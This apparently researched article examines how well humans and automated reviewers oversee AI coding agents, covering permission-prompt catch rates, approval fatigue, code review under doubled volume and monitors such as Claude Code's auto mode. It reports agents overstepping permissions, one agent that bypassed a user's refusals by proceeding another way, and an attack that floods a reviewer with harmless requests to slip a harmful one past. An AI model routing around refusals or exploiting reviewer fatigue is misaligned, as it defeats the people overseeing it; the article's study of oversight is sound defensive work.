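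Participants refused some actions far more often than others. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. A reasonable person might welcome the phone call, so approving it is hardly a failure of attention. Without that action, the refusal rate rises to about 68%. Yan therefore measured more than the ability to spot danger.

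*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, so they caught 45%. They also approved 110 of 120 harmless ones.

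Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on a conventional prompt. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv", which it has built from the raw invoice rows. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the prompt doesn't show where the file's contents came from, so a volunteer could read every word and still approve the request. The share of unsafe approvals fell when prompts showed more information, which suggests that missing information caused some of the errors.

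| Experiment | People who decided on each request | Bad requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

A likely reason for the gap is how often bad requests came up. When every second or third request is bad, participants soon learn to expect them. In Anthropic's experiment, a single dangerous command appeared among routine ones, which is closer to ordinary work with a coding agent. But the three experiments also differed in their participants, their displays and what they counted as bad, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of frequency.

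The 13.6% catch rate is the best available estimate for a rare dangerous command in a stream of coding prompts. It may not hold for human approvers in general, because none of the three experiments tested a specialist who receives an occasional request about a system they own.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

People approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's usage data. Anthropic says most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex. Its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention after approving many requests.

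The experiment supports that explanation better than the approval rate does. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent used to ask by default before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Most of these steps are part of the work the user requested, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful and the user wants the rest. Three users with very different habits would have almost the same approval rate:

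| User | Harmful requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and recognises every harmful request | 10 of 10 | 99.0% |
| Notices one harmful request | 1 of 10 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything without reading | 0 of 10 | 100% |

The catch rate falls from 100% to zero while the approval rate changes by one percentage point, so a company that knows only how often Ben approves can't tell which of these users he resembles.

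People who reject a prompt have not necessarily noticed danger, either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of developers in which 65% said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts, and many of those rejections may be meant to correct a misunderstanding or a wrong direction.

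Users reject far more often when the agent presents a plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, which shows that people do refuse some requests. A user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how many plans were dangerous. Plans also come up less often than individual commands, and they are written in ordinary language, which makes them easier to disagree with.

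Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A user who reads that line carefully still doesn't know what the command will do to their files.

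Users' settings are stronger evidence of fatigue than their approval rate. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had almost equally broad rules that allowed any program in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

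Some users let agents run some or all commands without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions to proceed without a prompt. In 31, the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do to the files (some reports are in both groups). An approval rate leaves out most of these cases because it counts only the prompts that users see.

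### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for signs of harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and included only accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A language model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

One scale measured how severe the harm was. A score of 0 meant that the user could fully reverse the action and that it affected only the local workspace, as with overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could separate requested from unrequested damage.

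Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval had the higher share at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose the mode themselves, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Developers working on production systems may prefer to approve each step, and a mistake there does more damage than in a test project. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. Auto mode users may leave the agent running for hours, which gives it more opportunities to cause harm in a single session. The article reports no adjustment for such differences.

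The shares also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose both modes had the same total number of sessions, including 24 each with serious unrequested harm, all flagged. If the systems flagged 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. To rule this out, a reader would need to know the share of all sessions in each mode that involved such harm.

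Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may have run under a user's standing rule, so it is also unclear how many followed a click on "approve". The data show that serious unrequested harm occurs in sessions with manual approval, but they are weak evidence of how much harm auto mode prevents.

### How software practitioners say they decide

In two studies from late 2026, practitioners described how they handle requests from agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) began with interviews of 18 people who use agents at work, mostly experienced developers. The main findings were then used to write a survey, which reached 115 practitioners through industry contacts and social media. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions, where they could choose more than one answer.

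| Reported habit | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

About 77% of the respondents look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Two-thirds are less likely to allow an action that doesn't fit the task, while 82% are more likely to allow one in an isolated environment. Most would never give an agent access to sensitive data (62%) or full administrator rights (56%).

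These are sensible rules of thumb, and several of them should apply to the deletion in Ana's production table. But they work only if the approver can tell from the prompt what kind of action it is, and a script that deletes files looks like any other script.

The interviews suggest why people stop applying such rules. One participant complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. A third often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may have been tired or in a hurry.

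Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One interviewee turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits he had tried to set.

In their November study, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They recruited participants in August and September 2026, mainly through LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific. They discarded most of the 583 submissions they received, including duplicates, suspected bots and answers that came too quickly.

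In the survey, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for access to the internet or outside services, at 36%. The share for destructive commands was between those two figures.

Developers who carefully review the code that agents write weren't clearly more careful when approving actions. Of those who reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers can inspect code after the agent has written it, but they have to predict what a command will do before approving it. Developers who compare the old and new versions of code line by line did report taking more care with four types of action, including destructive commands.

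Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. The researchers suggest that some developers may rely on watching the agent and interrupting it instead of studying each prompt, but they can't test this explanation with the survey data.

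Both studies rely on what people say about themselves, and neither measures how often people catch dangerous actions. Wu and colleagues also point out that a quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar or low-risk action. Nearly half of the October respondents say they read requests carefully, while the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed six in every seven dangerous commands. This difference may arise because the two groups were different people, because some respondents overestimate their care, or because people can read a command carefully without understanding its effect.

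### Habituation and automation bias

Researchers described both parts of this problem long before coding agents existed. Salerno and colleagues recount studies of security warnings that used brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments to record habituation, the decline in attention to something people see repeatedly. Research on Android phones found that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. People also tend to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it resembles ones they already know, according to work that Hossain and colleagues cite.

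Automation bias can affect even the first request a person sees. If the agent has been right all morning, its next command seems likely to be right too. People also monitor automated systems less closely when they are busy with other tasks, as developers usually are when a permission prompt appears. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted in 1983 that the less often a system fails, the less practice people get at catching its failures, and Wu and colleagues apply this to agents.

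Habituation would explain why the testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, but it can't easily explain why they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, unless earlier work with similar tools had already made them less attentive. Trust in the agent, unclear commands and the low stakes of a test environment may all have contributed. Anthropic's experiment doesn't separate these causes, so it gives little basis for predicting how much a company would gain if it only reduced the number of prompts.

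### Mass sign-off in foreclosures and health insurance

People also approve documents in bulk without checking them in offices that have no AI agents. In many US states, a lender that wants to repossess a home through the courts has to submit an affidavit, a sworn statement about the debt. The person who signs it declares personal knowledge of the facts. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, which is roughly one per minute of working time, and that he hadn't personally verified the facts in the affidavits.

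In 2010 the practice became a national scandal known as "robo-signing". GMAC called the fault technical and suspended evictions in 23 states. Two years later, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses. Stephan's signatures were genuine and his employer had authorised him to sign, so a check of his identity and authority would have found nothing wrong.

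In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported a similar pattern at the US health insurer Cigna. A computer system compared diagnoses with the tests and treatments that Cigna covered for them, and passed the mismatches to company doctors for a decision. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said the doctors approved the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

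Cigna disputed this account. It said the process was a simple way to match billing codes for common, low-cost tests and helped doctors get paid faster, and that it didn't deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. If the codes are enough to decide a claim, a doctor may have little to add, and a fast decision can still be correct. But 1.2 seconds isn't enough time to read a patient's file, so a doctor's name on such a denial isn't evidence that the doctor made a medical judgment about that patient.

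## Do reviewers catch errors in code that agents wrote?

Ben can check an agent's work more thoroughly in code review than at a permission prompt. If Ana's agent submits its column deletion as a pull request, he sees the whole migration script and can read it the next morning. Each submitted version stays the same, so he can come back to it. He can also run the script on a test copy of the database, search for programs that mention the column and ask for changes.

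Reviewers still have to understand the code. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes. They also cite Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found that developers had trouble reviewing unfamiliar code from agents and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. But tests check only what somebody thought to test. If the tests for Ana's database cover only the daily and monthly jobs, they will all pass after the deletion, and the yearly billing job will still fail.

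Reviewers also miss anything the agent did that left no trace in the code. If the agent read a password file while writing the script, Ben won't find that in the pull request.

### Experiments with planted bugs

Two experiments from 2026 used code with planted faults to test whether reviewers treat code differently when they believe that an AI wrote it.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code on a website that resembled an ordinary review tool. The page gave the author's job title, either the most junior level or "Principal", and stated whether the author had used AI. The researchers assigned these labels at random, so different people saw the same code under different labels. One piece contained four planted bugs, two contained two each, and the fourth, a noughts-and-crosses game, contained none. The author's seniority biased the reviews, but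 the AI label did not. The researchers expect seniority to have a smaller effect when the job levels are closer together.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) found that reviewers gave code labelled as partly AI-written the same scrutiny as unlabelled code but took more time over it. The study used eye tracking, which records where a person looks and for how long. The researchers took code that people had written before October 2021, when AI coding tools were not yet widely used, and added faults and signs of poor design. Some participants saw a comment attributing parts of the code to "CodeForgeAI", an invented tool, while others saw the same code without the comment. Each task had a ten-minute limit.

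Both results describe the effect of a label, not how many errors reviewers caught, so neither can be compared with the testers' 13.6% catch rate at permission prompts. Reviewers in the first experiment could have found seven of the eight planted bugs or only one, and the AI label could still have made no difference.

The code used in the experiments also limits what they show about agents. In the first, the only piece written by an AI was the game without planted bugs. In the second, people wrote all the code, and the researchers removed links to other files so that each piece could stand alone. An agent's script may be tidy and well commented but still rely on a false assumption about a program in another file, as with Ana's column. Neither experiment tested how often reviewers catch such errors.

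Reviewers can also err by trusting code that only looks correct or by rejecting useful work because an AI wrote it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, starts from the premise that reviewers have less direct signals for trust when an agent appears to be the author. If Ana wrote the script herself, Ben might know that she always checks for yearly jobs, but he can't tell from her agent's tidy formatting whether the agent checked for them.

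### Review at a company that doubled its output

Company records can't supply a catch rate either, because nobody knows how many faults the code contained, but they do show how much reviewing people did. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set engineers a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests they merged each month with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

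The company reached its target in the tenth month. The study's main figure, 2.09 times the baseline, counts all opened pull requests, merged or not, and leaves out developers who were inactive that month. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose to 2.31 times the baseline.

Not all of this growth was due to AI, since output also rose for reasons that affected everyone. Comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month, the researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI use. They warn that the size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. The company also set no limit on spending for AI tools, so other firms may see a smaller increase.

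| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | about 19% | about 84% |
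| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline, partly because more people were submitting them. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times the baseline, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. It seems unlikely that reviewers read the extra pull requests just as carefully and found nothing to say about any of them, although any one silent approval may follow a careful reading.

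Changes that were properly reviewed took longer. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 73 hours from first commit to completion in 2026, up from about 63 before the increase. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by letting work bypass human review. Late in the period, the company began to approve some pull requests automatically.

Reviewers did not neglect agents' code more than other code. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. By the end of the study period, however, about 90% of all pull requests carried the AI label, so reviewers could hardly give them all extra attention.

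### Fewer comments in other projects

Open projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests without traces of AI, and that share held steady from early 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI.

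The number of comments fell much further. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level on pull requests with traces of AI, and to 46% on the rest. Some of the second group may also contain AI-written code that left no trace. Reviewers with more to read may also have less time for everything, including handwritten code. A company that counts only whether a review took place would have missed most of this decline.

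*On Autopilot* (2026) found even less review of open-source work that people produced together with an AI. Of 19,263 such merged pull requests, 79% had no review or comment from anyone but the person who opened them. The share was 87% for contributors with no ownership of the existing code, whose work might be expected to get the closest checks. Pull requests that an AI agent produced alone received more reviews and comments on average. This may be because project members who see an agent's account on a request know that nobody has yet vouched for the code.

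*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (2026) also found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from people. The researchers take this as a sign that reviewers engage more actively with agents' work. Yet projects merged the agents' pull requests faster, perhaps because people give some agents simpler tasks. Comment counts can also mislead because automated tools comment too. At the company He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of all comments, and the researchers had to remove those comments before counting.

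### How doubled volume changes the time per change

Practitioners complain about the workload too. One article collected for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) is titled "AI Hasn't Made Developers Faster, It's Made Their Review Queues Longer!"

On a hypothetical team, eight engineers each spend five hours a week on review, or 40 hours in total. They submit 80 changes a week, and one person reviews each change, so each gets 30 minutes. With agents, the team submits 160 changes a week. If the engineers don't spend more time on review, each change gets 15 minutes.

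If the changes also grow from 35 to 61 lines, as the median did at the company in the study, review time per line falls from about 51 seconds to 15. If two people had to review every change, each would have seven and a half minutes per change. To keep the original 30 minutes with one reviewer, every engineer would have to spend ten hours a week on review, which would use up part of the time the agents saved.

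Reviewers can spend more time on some changes than on others. Ben can approve a spelling correction in ten seconds and spend an hour on the migration script. But he first has to recognise which change needs the hour, and a long queue makes that harder too.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, typically because it caused a problem. At the company in the study, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly while human review shrank. If the reviewers who stopped looking had been catching many serious faults, the share should have risen, unless the automated reviewers caught those faults instead or the code contained fewer of them.

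A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change. In the invented figures below, agents double the number of changes, the share of faulty ones stays the same, and reviewers catch far fewer. The faults that get through are also subtler, so people notice a smaller share of them soon after the merge.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
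| Changes submitted | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes among them | 50 | 100 |
| Faulty changes caught in review | 25 | 20 |
| Faulty changes merged | 25 | 80 |
| Noticed soon and reverted | 10 | 20 |
| Reverts per 1,000 changes submitted | 10 | 10 |
| Faulty changes left in the product | 15 | 60 |

The revert rate is the same in both columns, even though the catch rate drops from 50% to 20% and four times as many faults remain. The study doesn't show that this happened, but its revert figures can't rule it out.

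He and colleagues also checked whether developers who submitted AI-written changes had to repair them soon afterwards, as would be expected if careless reviews had let more faults through. In the week after a merge, these developers opened bug fixes in the same part of the codebase more often than developers who submitted other changes. But they also opened new features more often, by nearly the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general. The researchers call this result suggestive because they couldn't see whether a fix concerned the same files as the earlier change.

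Less reassuringly, the researchers also estimated that AI use raised bug fixes per developer to 2.6 times the earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have used the extra capacity to clear old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones without undoing the changes that introduced them. The researchers had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, which could have helped to distinguish the two.

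They interpret the stable rates as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and accept that they may have missed problems that take longer to appear. That seems right. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, since a high share of merged changes could reflect good code or lenient review. Reverts are also a poor measure of rare failures. If Ben approved the deletion of Ana's column in March and the yearly billing job failed the following January, the April figures would not show a revert.

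### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had tightened its review of AI-assisted changes by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off. Amazon's shopping site had suffered several outages, one of which kept customers from checking out for about six hours. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the newspaper cited internal emails and a briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, among other factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated the rule as fact.

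Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It says only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the damage to its own systems, which let a user error spread further than it should have.

Internal documents complicate this account. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes two versions of a document that the Financial Times had seen. The first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, but somebody deleted that reference before the meeting. In documents obtained by CNBC, Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after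 outages* cites press reports that, for 90 days, engineers who change any of about 335 critical systems must get additional approvals, document their work and pass automated checks.

Both accounts could be true if Amazon tightened review for critical systems regardless of how engineers write the code. The claim that Amazon requires sign-off for AI-assisted changes rests on the newspaper's reading of internal messages, and Amazon denies it, so it is not an established example of such a policy. Amazon does confirm that it introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" after an earlier incident in its cloud business, which it blames on misconfigured access controls.

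None of these accounts includes the number of faults the additional reviewers caught. In the one incident that Amazon links to an AI tool, a second engineer would have helped only if they had known the wiki was out of date. Senior engineers may be more likely to know such things, but there are fewer of them.

In the invented team of eight, suppose three engineers are senior and the other five submit 100 of the 160 weekly changes, all with AI help. Under a rule like the one reported, the three seniors would have 15 hours a week to review those 100 changes, or nine minutes per change. The five juniors would have 25 hours to review the seniors' 60 changes, or 25 minutes per change. The changes the rule treats as riskier would get about a third as much review time as the others.

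## Ways to make approvers catch more

An approver has limited attention, and every request uses some of it. Suppose Ben has to answer 200 permission prompts in a day and spends 30 seconds on each. That takes 100 minutes, and 30 seconds isn't enough to find out which programs read a database column. If other safeguards settle 196 of the requests, he can spend five minutes on each of the remaining four, for a total of only 20 minutes.

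Approvers may spend even less than 30 seconds on each prompt. In Yan's experiment, the participants who approved or refused every action took 142 seconds on average for 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each.

Showing Ben fewer prompts also carries a risk, because he never sees a harmful request among the other 196. Turan (2026) simulated this trade-off in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A program scored 125 proposed actions for risk and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until they reached capacity, and each further request made them 2 percentage points less reliable, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer received every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer received 64% of them.

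An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by sending 50 harmless requests before a harmful one. If the program passes 88% of the harmless requests to the reviewer, the harmful one arrives 45th. That is 20 past the reviewer's capacity of 25, and each request past capacity adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a miss, so the reviewer has a 40% chance of missing it. If the program passes on only 26%, the harmful request arrives 14th and the reviewer catches it.

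These results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. They show that asking more often can be less safe, but not how many requests a real person can handle.

### Automated reviewers that take over routine requests

Claude Code's auto mode cuts the number of prompts by sorting the agent's actions into three tiers. Anthropic describes them as follows:

- Tier 1 covers tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, and commands that the user's own rules allow. These run immediately. Auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would let the agent run any program.
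- Tier 2 covers changes to files inside the project folder. They also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
- Tier 3 covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and outside tools. A second language model approves or blocks each of these actions.

The check in tier 3 has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the second stage has the model reason through the same material before it decides. Anthropic published these error rates for an early version in March 2026:

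| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees: harmless ones blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the unnecessary blocks but lets more of the harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate was measured on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

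The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for approval. It also withholds the results of the agent's tools because they may contain an attacker's instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history.

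Ana's request to tidy the database is similarly vague, so the check should block the column deletion. But the check looks for consent from Ana, the person using the agent. If she had named the column, it might have let the deletion through without Ben hearing of it. This kind of reviewer can replace many of Ana's permission prompts, but not the approval of someone outside the session.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the check blocked the agent when it tried to use a role with full administrative control.

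Anthropic later strengthened the check with the help of Apollo Research, an AI safety company that attacked it with synthetic cases. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. The 17%, 11% and 7% figures come from test sets that differ too much to show a trend.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when its latest models ran without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of how much the automated reviewer helped.

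Anthropic described the March version as no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Users can still write an "ask" rule for a particular tool, which prevents every mode from approving that tool's actions automatically. Ana's company could write one for its production database tool, but the prompt would go to Ana, so Ben's approval would still need its own gate.

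OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a comparable reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex works in a sandbox that limits the files and network addresses it can reach, and a second agent decides whether to allow requests to go beyond those limits. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI shows its reviewer Codex's visible messages and tool results. These give the reviewer more context but also expose it to any misleading text they contain.

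*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates how an automated reviewer reduces the number of requests people must answer, with figures from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3, so people had to answer 3 requests instead of 720.

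In tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, but those requests weren't necessarily harmless, because some users may have approved them out of habit. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer. The reviewer never examines actions inside the sandbox, where an agent can still damage the files it is allowed to edit.

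OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox first if too many routine actions need review. For example, a company might let the agent write to a scratch folder or run one specific test command. Narrow permissions like these remove little protection, but a rule that allows every Python command would remove much of it.

### Rules that users set before the agent starts

Users can also settle requests in advance by writing rules. Yan tested this in August 2026 with three groups. In the first, 34 participants decided on every action. In the second, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. For the remaining 44, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that the user hadn't requested.

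| | Person decides on every action | Model decides first | Person sets rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setup |

The people who set rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action (95% interval: 8 to 32 points). Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rules group, so assignment was not fully random, but the result was similar among the participants recruited before then.

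The rules blocked little because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them as prompts. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The rules group approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. The reason for the difference is unclear, partly because the 67% covers only the actions that each person's rules sent back.

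Firm rules can also stop useful work. The "never" rules that participants wrote blocked 11 actions that the task required. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked only unrequested actions in this experiment, but participants didn't know what the agent would ask for, and just 10 of the 35 chose that rule.

A company can write narrower rules than "ask before deleting something". For example, a rule might forbid Ana's agent to drop any production column that a program has read in the past 13 months. That would protect the column used by the yearly billing job without the agent having to ask Ben, as long as the database keeps records of reads for that long. Somebody has to write the rule and update it as the systems change.

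Yan suggests that software could propose narrow rules based on a user's repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient. This could turn a habit of careless clicking into a standing permission, so the user would have to review each proposal. Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action before it runs. Yan tested neither idea. With the countdown, silence would count as approval, so it wouldn't suit a column deletion.

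### Displays that show what several steps add up to

Under any set of rules, some requests need a person's judgment, and the approver needs the relevant facts to make it. A trusted display can describe one action accurately but omit the earlier steps that make it harmful. Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens, with 20 volunteers per screen.

The simplest screen gave a short description of the action, and the next added its exact inputs. Another also showed the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's steps in time order. The last contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the action's consequence. In the invoice example, the user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals. This last screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It also showed the user's instruction and let the volunteer open the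 supporting log entries, but didn't indicate whether the request broke the instruction.

| Information on the screen | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact inputs | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Inputs, user's instruction and full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

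Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Arranging them by consequence raised the catch rate by another 8 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 20, so the arrangement may have had no effect on approvals. The arrangement did save time compared with the log. When the danger depended on a chain of steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

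Volunteers took at least twice as long with either of the fuller screens as with the short description, and they found the fuller screens more demanding. Few approvers would spend 33 seconds on each of 200 prompts, so a fuller screen works best after a company has reduced the number of requests.

The consequence screen also depends on a monitoring program that records the agent's actions and tracks which data the agent used to make each file. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. If the monitor misses a violation, the summary won't include the warning sign, and an approver who trusts the summary may not look further. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice when summaries are deliberately wrong.

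A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

Software can also do a test run of a command to see its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, an automated reviewer that runs each command in a closed-off container and records changed files, attempted network connections and any passwords the command read. A language model receives a short report of these effects and decides whether to block the command. If it does, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

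For example, `make clean && make` is a common command for deleting temporary files and rebuilding a program. A project's configuration file determines what the command deletes, so it might remove only temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another.

On an existing benchmark, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six other systems. On a second benchmark, which the researchers built around harm hidden inside tools, the figures were 7.8% with Caper and at least 35.3% with the others. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the matching harmless tasks. The comparison included Claude Code's auto mode, but with another company's model replacing its usual reviewer, so that result doesn't measure the commercial product.

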